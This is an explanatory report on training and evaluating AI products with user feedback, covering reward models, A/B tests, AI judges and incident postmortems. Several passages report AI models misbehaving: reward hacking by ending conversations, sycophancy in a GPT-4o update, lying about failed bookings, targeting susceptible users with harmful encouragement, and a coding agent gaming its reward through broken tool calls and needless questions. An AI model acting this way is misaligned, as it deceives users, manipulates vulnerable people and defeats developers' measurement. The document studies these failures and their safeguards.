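Users liked the new versions more, although hearts rose by somewhat less than the reward model predicted. Both predictions are within the published margins of error. The smaller rise is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 19%. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although many came from the same users.

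Helpfulness scores from the experts' reward model fell. Han and colleagues report losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because such scores have no natural zero. Only differences between scores are meaningful, as with the model strengths in Chatbot Arena's formula. If the published scores are on the same scale as those strengths, a drop of 0.25 means that an expert would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but not drastic loss.

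The model trained with the highest weight also learned to end conversations for no reason. One user who kept typing gibberish got a new goodbye each time. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. Replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Even if the word caused that, using it four times as often would raise hearts by only about 2%, so most of the 28% increase must have had another cause, likely the more cheerful tone the researchers noticed. The biggest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

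Hearts also carried little information about accuracy. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. The reward model also penalized some correct refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety score to offset the penalty.

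Meta also proposes using the reward model to decide which new versions to release. Across ten earlier models, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, but none of those models had been trained to earn hearts. Used alone, the score would have ranked the version that kept saying goodbye as the best of the three, so the researchers recommend combining it with tests of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

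### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already run into a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations.

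Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This can happen even if nobody changes the existing signals. With Meta's weights, adding 0.3 for approval to the existing 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for the other signal cuts helpfulness from 70% of the total weight to 54%.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter. OpenAI had to weigh the good results against a few testers' unease, and it launched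 the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

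Both the A/B results and the testers' unease were human feedback. Each user in an A/B test judges their own conversation, and the developer sees only the average. A user whose weak business plan is praised may be pleased and can't tell that the model praises everyone's. A tester who tries ten bad plans can see the pattern, and OpenAI's testers could also compare it with the company's written standard, the Model Spec. They were better placed to notice this fault, but there were few of them and they had no number to compare with the A/B average. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, Willison (2025) says the biggest miss was letting the automated tests and A/B tests outweigh the testers' concerns.

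The A/B test was also a poor check on this change because one of its metrics was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which was also the source of the new reward signal. If training had taught the model to please users at their own expense, that would have counted as success in the test.

A *New York Times* investigation gives a less favourable account of the decision. As The Decoder summarises it, a version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone called it too sycophantic before the launch. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The accounts disagree about how clear the warning was, but in both, people who knew the model well had doubts and the company went with the usage data.

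Removing thumbs-up ratings from training would not have removed this pressure. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that choosing launches by A/B test is itself a form of optimisation. A company that releases an update only if more users return does something very similar to a training step. Over many updates, the product can drift towards whatever keeps people coming back, even if nobody intends it.

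OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence against the model is only qualitative. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

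### Models that single out susceptible users

The GPT-4o update flattered so many people that OpenAI noticed within days. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already studied a kind of harm that would be much harder to spot. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by language models.

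In one setting, the user asked for a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the agent admitted the error. After training, the agent often claimed that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip.

In another setting, users discussed temptations such as drugs with a therapy chatbot. Most rated responsible advice highly, but 2% gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. The background descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model learned to identify them from these hints and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

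An A/B test would be very unlikely to catch this. If the encouragement raises approval among the 2% from 70% to 90%, average approval rises by 0.4 percentage points. By the earlier rule of thumb for sample sizes, a developer would need about 210,000 ratings per version to detect that difference, and would then read it as an improvement.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the models' scores on publicly available safety tests. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the agent from lying about bookings, but the agent learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to notice.

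The researchers wrote the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the study shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how many real people would give it. The models are also old and small, though the same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Later evidence from real people shows milder effects. Meta's and OpenAI's models became warmer or more flattering, and neither company reports looking for or finding signs that its model had singled out susceptible users.

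Rare harms can matter a great deal in a product of this size. The Decoder reports that the *New York Times* identified nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases don't show that training on approval was the cause, but no average rating would have revealed them.

### Training on what users write

Hearts and thumbs show only whether a user liked an answer, but in a follow-up message the user can also explain what was wrong with it. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on such messages from WildChat. In about 27% of the messages, users repeated a request and gave feedback. For each of these, the model used the feedback to rewrite its earlier answer, and training made it more likely to produce the rewrite and less likely to produce the original.

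For requests with no follow-up, the researchers used a language model to summarise each user's preferences from past conversations. The model being trained then wrote 64 answers, and a reward model picked the best and worst for that user.

Ten people compared the trained models with the original and preferred them 72.6% of the time for the first method and 74.0% for the second. But some of that improvement could come from extra training of any kind. The researchers checked this with control versions that left out the users' feedback or preferences. An AI judge then estimated how often each version's answers would beat ChatGPT's original ones:

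| Version | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Original model | 32.5% |
| Rewrites without seeing the feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites using the feedback | 52.0% |
| Reward model without user preferences | 47.9% |
| Reward model with user preferences | 51.3% |

The rewrites raised the win rate by 19.5 points, but 13.8 of those came without any feedback. Feedback added the other 5.7 points, and user preferences added 3.4. These contributions may be underestimates, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges often fail to recognise repairs that a model could make only with feedback.

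Filtering accounted for most of the improvement in a separate comparison, where the rewrites gained 23.4 points after the researchers discarded poor examples and only 2.5 points without that step. One of the filters dropped any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original answer. This protects the model from harmful or confused feedback, but it also makes the use of complaints depend on an automated grader, so training may never use a complaint about a problem the grader can't detect.

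Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without both the rewrites and the reward model. They take a reply from the log and ask how likely the model would have been to write each token (a word or part of a word) if it had known what the user would say next. Each token gets the score

A = log (probability knowing the follow-up / probability without it)

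In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The assistant replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects to the extra words. If the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6 but gives it 0.15 after seeing the complaint, the comma's score is log(0.15/0.6), or about −1.4, so training makes it less likely. The probability of "YES" stays the same or rises. A thumbs-down would apply to the whole reply, but this method can penalize just the part that caused the complaint.

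The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for containing feedback, and separately on 14,000 random ones:

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Maths and coding (ArenaHard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
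| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and they are smaller or absent with random conversations. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved by 8.2 points on general requests but lost 1.2 on maths and coding. The rise on IFEval is useful evidence because a program rather than an AI judge checks the answers.

Personal preferences are still a problem. If a user asks for an email to be rewritten more formally, the method makes words such as "Hey" less likely for everyone who asks for a similar email. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method doesn't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. However, the method largely ignores irrelevant messages, and the scores were close to zero when a user moved on to an unrelated question.

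### Training on accepted edits

Programmers who use a code editor such as Cursor give feedback all the time by accepting, changing or deleting its suggestions. Cursor's makers train its autocomplete feature on these decisions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simple reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

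0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when its confidence is lower. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and for jumps to other parts of the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions in total as before but had to dismiss far fewer bad ones.

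The acceptance rate on its own can mislead. GitHub originally designed Copilot to maximise that rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this can favour many short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. The company therefore began to count how many accepted characters stayed in the code. An early version of its next model then padded its suggestions with comments, so GitHub penalised the comments. GitHub reports that the finished model raised accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

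For another Copilot feature, which predicts a programmer's next edit, GitHub used an AI grader as the reward signal and used acceptance only in A/B tests of the finished models. This makes the A/B test a more independent check than it was for GPT-4o. In the November 2025 release, the acceptance rate rose by 26.5% and the model showed 24.5% fewer suggestions. If these are relative changes, users accepted about 4% fewer suggestions overall. That may be a good trade, since they also hid suggestions less often, but the 26.5% figure overstates how much more the model helped.

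In 2026 Cursor extended its approach to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it if it hasn't become worse. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

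Cursor gives no margins of error for these figures. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which could have pleased users even if its code was no better. Most feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, so a bug that appears the following week can't affect the reward.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures. It noticed the second by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and then changed the reward.

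Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to pull off with real users, who want their work done and will object if it isn't. They add that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want. That condition is hard to meet, and both of these hacks worked because the reward left something out. But users who can run the code are at least in a good position to object.

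### How well the safeguards work

The simplest safeguard is to limit how much approval counts. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the total is correctness plus *w* times approval, the flattering answer wins only when *w* is above 0.5. But if the correctness grader gives the flattering answer 0.79, almost the same as the honest one, a weight of 0.03 is enough. A low weight therefore protects against errors that the other graders detect, but approval still decides between answers that they score almost equally. In Meta's experiment, the model with a weight of 0.1 showed no obvious reward hacking, but its use of "bye" nearly tripled.

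Han and colleagues suggest that future work use a stricter rule, counting approval only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness. In the example above, a minimum correctness of 0.7 would rule out the first flattering answer at any weight. It would not rule out the one that scores 0.79, so this rule also depends on how good the other graders are.

Adding more reward signals helps only if they catch different errors, and a new signal can dilute one that was working, as OpenAI found.

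Longer-term measures work best when later events test the answer. Code that remains in a project after a month has probably survived some use, though it may contain hidden errors. A user's return to a chatbot is weaker evidence of a good answer, since the flattering "HH" version reportedly scored highest on that measure.

Meta chose hearts partly because they predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week, but the link is weak. Users had 8% higher odds of staying for every 10 percentage points more of their first-day replies that had a heart. The 28% increase in hearts in Meta's test only raised the overall share of replies with a heart from 0.1% to 0.128%. At the same rate, that would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%, even if hearts caused users to stay.

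Separate tests for sycophancy have produced the clearest published improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. On a fixed set of conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

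Goodhart's law applies to this score too. The system card does not state whether training and testing used the same grader. If they did, the model may partly have learned to avoid what that grader labels as flattery. General tests can also miss the problem. When Williams and colleagues ran public sycophancy tests on the model that had learned to target 2% of users, it scored the same as before training. In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health, built around cases its existing models handled badly. Such tests are more likely to expose harm to a small group, but only if the developer already knows which conversations to include.

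## How development teams combine feedback with automated tests

Users' complaints are a good source of test cases that developers did not think to include. Development teams therefore use complaints to find faults and automated tests to stop the same faults from coming back. Most of their published accounts of this practice describe their own products, and few compare it with any other approach.

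### One complaint from report to release

Suppose the customer with the broken lamp sees the bank statement, reopens the chat, gives a thumbs-down and writes "You refunded the wrong order." The shop's team could handle the complaint like this:

1. Link the rating to its transcript, including the tool calls and the version of the agent. Without these, the team knows that a refund went wrong but not what information the agent had.
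2. Find the cause. The order lookup listed the kettle first, and the agent refunded the first item without asking.
3. Look for similar failures. Among 1,000 sessions where the customer had several recent orders, the team finds 40 wrong refunds, only three of which drew a complaint.
4. Write a test that reproduces the fault. A simulated customer has two orders and a broken lamp, and a program checks which order the agent refunded. The current agent should fail.
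5. Fix the agent, for example by telling it to confirm the item when there is more than one order, and run all the tests, old and new.
6. Release the new version to a share of users, then compare ratings, repeat contacts and wrong refunds with those of the old version.

The test in step 4 is easy to get wrong. Anthropic advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an agent passed, and that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. It also recommends keeping a solution known to pass, to prove that the task is possible.

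The team should also test cases where the agent doesn't need to ask. If it only tests whether the agent asks which item broke, the agent may end up asking everyone, including customers with a single order. Anthropic had this difficulty with web search in Claude. It needed some test questions that required a search and others that Claude should answer from memory, and getting the balance right took many rounds of changes.

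Agents behave differently from run to run, so a single pass is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that picks the right order 75% of the time will pass three runs in a row only 42% of the time (0.75³). Anthropic recommends this stricter measure, the chance of passing every run, for agents that serve customers. For a tool that needs only one working answer out of several, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one success, which is 98% over three runs (1 − 0.25³).

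Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures instead of waiting to collect hundreds. A set this small can reveal only large effects. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, 30 tasks with a pass rate near 50% would reliably show only changes of about 35 percentage points or more. Anthropic reasons that changes made early in an agent's development often have large effects, and that a mature agent needs more or harder tasks.

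A test suite built from complaints also has their selection bias. A wrong refund that the customer never notices doesn't become a test, so an agent can pass the whole suite and still make mistakes that nobody has reported. The pass rate is useful for comparing versions of an agent, but it doesn't estimate how often the agent succeeds with real customers.

In step 6, the team should run both versions at once if it can. If it only compares the weeks before and after the fix, a holiday rush or a delayed delivery van could change the ratings. Even with both versions running, the team would need about 30,000 sessions per version to confirm that wrong-order complaints had fallen from 5 to 1 in every 10,000 sessions. For a fault this rare, the test from step 4 gives better evidence that the fix worked. The gradual release is more useful for finding side effects, such as customers who dislike the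 extra question.

### What each method contributes

Anthropic's guide compares six ways of learning how an agent performs, based on its own work and its customers':

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness | When to use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests | Fast, repeatable and harmless to users | False confidence if the tasks differ from real use | Before launch and after every change |
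| Monitoring of live sessions | Covers real behaviour at scale | Users meet the problem first, and there is no answer key | Continuously after launch |
| A/B tests | Measure the effect on real users | Take days or weeks and explain little | For significant changes, given enough traffic |
| User feedback | Turns up problems nobody expected, with real examples | Sparse, self-selected and rarely explained | Sort through it constantly |
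| Reading transcripts | Catches subtle faults | Slow, with uneven coverage | Read a sample every week |
| Structured human grading | The most trustworthy judgements | Expensive, and graders disagree | To calibrate AI judges and grade subjective work |

Anthropic writes that teams with automated tests can adopt a new model in days while others need weeks. This claim comes from its experience as a developer, not from a controlled comparison. Anthropic gives no measurements, and teams that build tests early may be better organised in other ways.

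Anthropic's development of Claude Code, its coding agent, shows one order in which a team might adopt human feedback and automated tests. Anthropic began with quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. It later added tests for narrow qualities, such as concise answers and correct file edits, and then for harder ones, such as whether the agent writes more elaborate code than the task needs. Descript, a video-editing company, similarly moved from grading by hand to using AI judges. Its product team wrote the criteria, and people check the judges periodically.

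A test's purpose can change over time. Anthropic starts with tasks the agent mostly fails, to measure whether it is improving. Once the agent passes nearly all of them, Anthropic adds them to a regression suite, a set of tests that should always pass, to detect when a change has broken something.

Anthropic compares combining feedback with automated tests to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice can stop a fault that slips through a hole in another. This works only if the checks miss different faults. In some of the incidents below, one fault got past many kinds of check.

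### Four signals at an app builder

Rork's agent builds thousands of mobile apps a day from users' descriptions. *Evaluating AI Agents at Production Scale* (Kryzhanouski, 2025), a case study for the computing association USENIX, describes how the company arrived at its mix of measures and which measures failed.

Rork's engineers first tried a few apps and said which model "felt better", by which some meant fewer crashes and others meant nicer looks. Rork then added like and dislike buttons. Users whose apps crashed pressed dislike, but those whose apps worked often pressed nothing. Lin and colleagues had found the opposite bias on Bing Copilot, where thumbs ratings were more positive than users' messages, so a team has to check which way ratings are skewed on its own product. Rork next counted errors in the generated code, but a new prompt would cut one type of error by 4% and raise another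 by 4%, and nobody could tell whether the apps had improved.

The company now combines four signals:

- Reverts, where a user discards a new version of an app and returns to the old one. This costs the user time and progress, so it is good evidence of dissatisfaction. But some users put up with poor results, and others revert over trifles.
- A score from −10 to +10 that GPT-4 gives each message according to how the project seems to be going. "The app won't even start" gets −10, "Make this button bigger" gets +3, and a request to prepare for the app store gets +10.
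- Counts of technical errors. Five types accounted for 94% of them, which told the team what to change in its prompts.
- Tests of whether the finished apps work. A photography app, for instance, must take a picture, offer at least three filters and save the result. A full run of 30 prompts with 30 checks each is expensive, so Rork saves it for major decisions.

Kryzhanouski reports that the message scores had a 67% correlation with whether users were still active after 30 days, compared with 41% for how often they used the product and 34% for satisfaction surveys. He gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The scores may also reflect the user more than the agent. Someone who asks for a payment system has a serious project and is likely to return next month even if the agent is mediocre. Outside an A/B test, the average score could therefore rise just because the company had attracted more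 serious customers.

Rork also uses the scores to help individual users. If someone's score falls below −4, staff can offer support before that person gives up. They could not do this with only an average rating at the end of the month.

### Faults that users noticed first

In August 2025 a growing number of people complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models:

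- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs.
- From 25 August, a misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- Around the same date, a change to how Claude picks each token exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a chip. The most likely token sometimes dropped out of consideration altogether.

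The reports were hard to interpret. The early ones looked like the usual mix of good and bad feedback, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Only 0.8% of Sonnet 4's requests were misrouted until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change began sending more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% were misrouted. Once a request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-ups were likely to go there too, so some people got a string of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't at first connect them with the routine change.

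Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Also, even if every misrouted request had failed, a fault in 0.8% of requests would lower an average score by less than a point, which is hard to detect in evaluations that Anthropic describes as noisy. A user was much more likely to be affected than any single request, because each user sends many. If routing had been random, someone who sent 45 requests would have had a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. By the end, about 30% of Claude Code users had had at least one misrouted message.

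Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, a month after the fault began. It promised to make its evaluations more sensitive, run them continuously on the live systems, and develop better tools for following up on users' reports.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, that autumn, although neither its own use of the agent nor its main product statistics showed a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact conversation and the hardware that had run it. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. It also moved all OpenAI staff to the same setup as customers.

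They found several small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so they removed it. A bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Performance also fell when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more, and a growing share of sessions used such summaries. Session length had stayed fairly steady, but users were connecting more outside tools to the agent, and the team's evaluations favoured simpler setups.

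Users correctly reported that tasks were taking longer, but their complaints were misleading about the cause. The system's response times had improved, and in a few of the reported sessions the team saw the model retrying commands and waiting longer each time.

Anthropic had another episode in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes:

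| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | A bug cleared it at every turn, so the agent forgot why it was doing things |
| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 April | 20 April | Code quality fell |

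The bug in the second row got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and employees' own use. Two unrelated experiments had hidden it from staff, and it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. After reports came in, Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The instruction to keep messages short had passed weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible.

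The reduction in reasoning was a different kind of problem, because Anthropic's tests had measured its effects correctly. They showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, but could not show whether users would welcome the trade. Anthropic made the change because some users had complained of long delays, and reversed it because others complained about quality. Most users kept the new setting even after Anthropic made it easier to see, so a team that took their behaviour as implicit feedback would have concluded that they were content.

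In all three episodes, a company investigated its own product and published what it found. Companies have less reason to write up an investigation that found nothing, so we can't estimate from these accounts how often a wave of complaints is a false alarm. They do show that user reports can reveal faults that capable teams with extensive tests missed. After the 2026 episode, Anthropic said it would have more employees use the public version, run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the prompt, and release risky changes gradually.

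### Calibrating an AI judge

Once people have labelled some transcripts, a team can try to have an AI judge apply the same standard to thousands more. To calibrate the judge, the team sets aside half of the labelled sample and runs the judge on the rest. The team measures how well the judge's labels match the human ones, reads the cases where they differ, and revises the judge's rubric until the agreement is good enough. Then it runs the judge on the half it set aside. Agreement on that half is the more reliable measure, because the revisions may have fitted the rubric to quirks of the cases the team read.

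Suppose support managers label 200 refund sessions. In the first 100, the judge keeps passing refunds for the wrong order because its rubric covers only whether the agent issued a refund. The team adds an instruction to compare the order number with the item the customer described, then runs the revised judge on the other 100 sessions, of which the managers passed 60 and failed 40. The judge fails 3 of the 60 good sessions (*f* = 0.05) and passes 10 of the 40 bad ones (*g* = 0.25).

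These error rates can correct the judge's score on live sessions. Rearranging the earlier formula for a reported score gives

a = (reported score − g) / (1 − f − g)

If the judge passes 70% of live sessions, the estimated share of good ones is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.70, or 64%. But the estimate of *g* comes from only 40 bad sessions, so the true value could easily be as low as 0.12 or as high as 0.38. With those values, the corrected share would be 70% or 56%. The team would need far more labels to detect a five-point improvement.

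Anthropic advises using a separate LLM judge to grade each quality and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the evidence. It considers occasional human review enough once the system works well. That is reasonable only while the agent's work resembles the sample that people labelled. The Remote Labor Index judge matched people's overall acceptance rate on four models but later overstated the success of newer ones. Teams therefore need new human labels when they change the agent's model, and also when they change the judge's.

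### Building metrics from a few dozen ratings

Calibration assumes that the team can write down what a good answer contains. Often the team has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and must work out from them what the users cared about. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated this step.

The program starts from a description of the task and some answers rated by people. A language model writes 17 candidate judges, most of which check a single quality or apply a short rubric. The program adds these to a bank of 48 existing metrics and picks the 30 that look most relevant. It scores the rated answers with all 30 and uses a regression to find the weighted combination that best matches the human ratings. It keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, fits the regression again, and drops any new judge whose score goes down when ratings go up.

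Partial least squares regression suits this problem because there may be nearly as many metrics as ratings, and many of the metrics overlap. It finds the single weighted combination of metrics that varies most closely with the ratings, instead of estimating each metric's effect separately.

Ryan and colleagues measured success with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Leaving ties aside, it is

τ = (pairs of answers ranked as people rank them − pairs ranked the other way) / all pairs

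The table compares an AI judge using the instructions originally given to human raters with AutoMetrics, for each of two underlying models:

| Task and human feedback | Qwen3-32B: judge | Qwen3-32B: AutoMetrics | GPT-4o-mini: judge | GPT-4o-mini: AutoMetrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simplifying sentences, scored 1–100 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Chatbot helpfulness, scored 1–5 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
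| Product descriptions, thumbs up or down | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Code completion, accepted or rejected | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Travel plans, scored 1–5 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The paper reports a correlation up to 33.4% higher than the AI judge's, with the largest gain on product descriptions, but the detailed results for Qwen3-32B on that task imply a gain of about 40%. Relative gains can make weak metrics look better than they are. On code completion, the correlation rose nearly sixfold, from 0.025 to 0.145, but the metric still barely predicts which suggestions programmers will accept. On sentence simplification, a tau of 0.32 means the metric ranks about 66% of pairs the same way people do, compared with about 65% for the judge.

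With Qwen3-32B, the margins of error overlap on every task except code completion, so the evidence for the other four gains is weaker. The failure on travel plans with GPT-4o-mini may be due to having only 37 plans to learn from. In a separate test on three larger datasets, performance levelled off at about 80 ratings.

Ryan and colleagues also used AutoMetrics to improve an agent's instructions for τ-bench's airline tasks. The agent's success rate rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when they used the benchmark's own database check as the target. The margins of error are too wide to show a real difference between the two results. The metrics were also learned from ratings produced by that same check, not by people. The experiment therefore shows that learned metrics can stand in for a clear rule, but it does not show that they can safely replace users' opinions.

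A metric built with one model performed worse when another model ran it. Ryan and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the whole procedure when a team changes the judge's model. They also want a person to inspect the chosen metrics, because a regression on so few ratings can fit chance patterns in the sample.

### Experts who write the criteria

Some teams can't use ratings because users don't know what a good answer looks like. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a three-person university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. One of the researchers joined the team, attended its daily meetings and read its messages.

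The team wanted examples of good advice from the university's teaching consultants. It gave up on recording real consultations because that would have required consent from lecturers, who often wanted their problems kept private. It then staged four conversations, but the transcripts took too much cleaning. Finally, it built a program that played a lecturer, and 18 experts typed their advice to it in more than 130 conversations. That was still too few for training, so a model generated 1,000 imitations, which nobody had time to check directly.

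The developers first drafted the AI judge's criteria from online guides but found them too generic. They then ran three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, who edited the draft and compared the judge's scores with their own. The experts made the descriptions more specific, but several found it hard to remember that they were assessing the criteria, not the chatbot. Most of their edits were small because they couldn't immediately see how changing a criterion affected the judge's scores.

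The team next asked experts to grade the chatbot's answers so that it could compare their grades with the judge's. The experts had to read each conversation, choose the relevant criteria and justify every score. This proved too tedious, so the developers took over the grading. They believed the workshops had taught them how an expert would decide. They then adjusted the judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own.

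This saved time but weakened the calibration. If the developers had misunderstood the experts, the judge would have repeated their mistake, and its close agreement with the developers would have hidden the problem. The developers could have checked for this by comparing the judge's grades with a small set of new expert grades.

The team also doubted the value of criteria on which nearly every answer got full marks, since these didn't help distinguish its chatbot from a standard GPT model. That doubt makes sense for the comparison, but under Anthropic's approach such criteria would move into the regression suite, where developers could use them to detect that a later version had lost an ability.

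Szymanski and colleagues studied only one university team and did not measure whether the experts' involvement improved the chatbot. The consultants trusted the project because colleagues ran it, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial company. One consultant still remarked on giving "all my tips and tricks" to a system that might take over some of the work.

### What the feedback loop costs

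The most obvious drawback of human feedback is the time it takes. Pisupati and colleagues measured 20 minutes per customer-support transcript. At that rate, 80 labels take about 27 hours and 200 take about 67, and labeling the same transcripts twice to measure agreement adds more. Experts also tire, and one consultant in the university study could manage only two or three simulated conversations at a sitting. Kryzhanouski suggests spending 15% to 20% of the development budget on evaluation, though that is one engineer's estimate.

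Privacy rules limit what a team can learn from its logs. During the August 2025 faults, Anthropic's rules restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not reported. This protected users but kept engineers from seeing many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce. User reports are therefore valuable partly because they give engineers conversations they are allowed to read. The restrictions also make the search for similar cases in step 3 much harder, and the people who report problems largely determine which failures the team can study.

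The users who meet a fault before the team finds it also pay for the process. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 sessions a day, a new fault spoils one in 1,000, and 5% of the affected users report it. The table compares releasing the new version to everyone with releasing it to 5% of sessions:

| | Everyone | 5% of sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoiled sessions per day | 10 | 0.5 |
| Average wait for the first report | 2 days | 40 days |
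| Spoiled sessions up to the first report | 20 | 20 |
| Further spoiled sessions if the fix takes a week | 70 | 3 or 4 |

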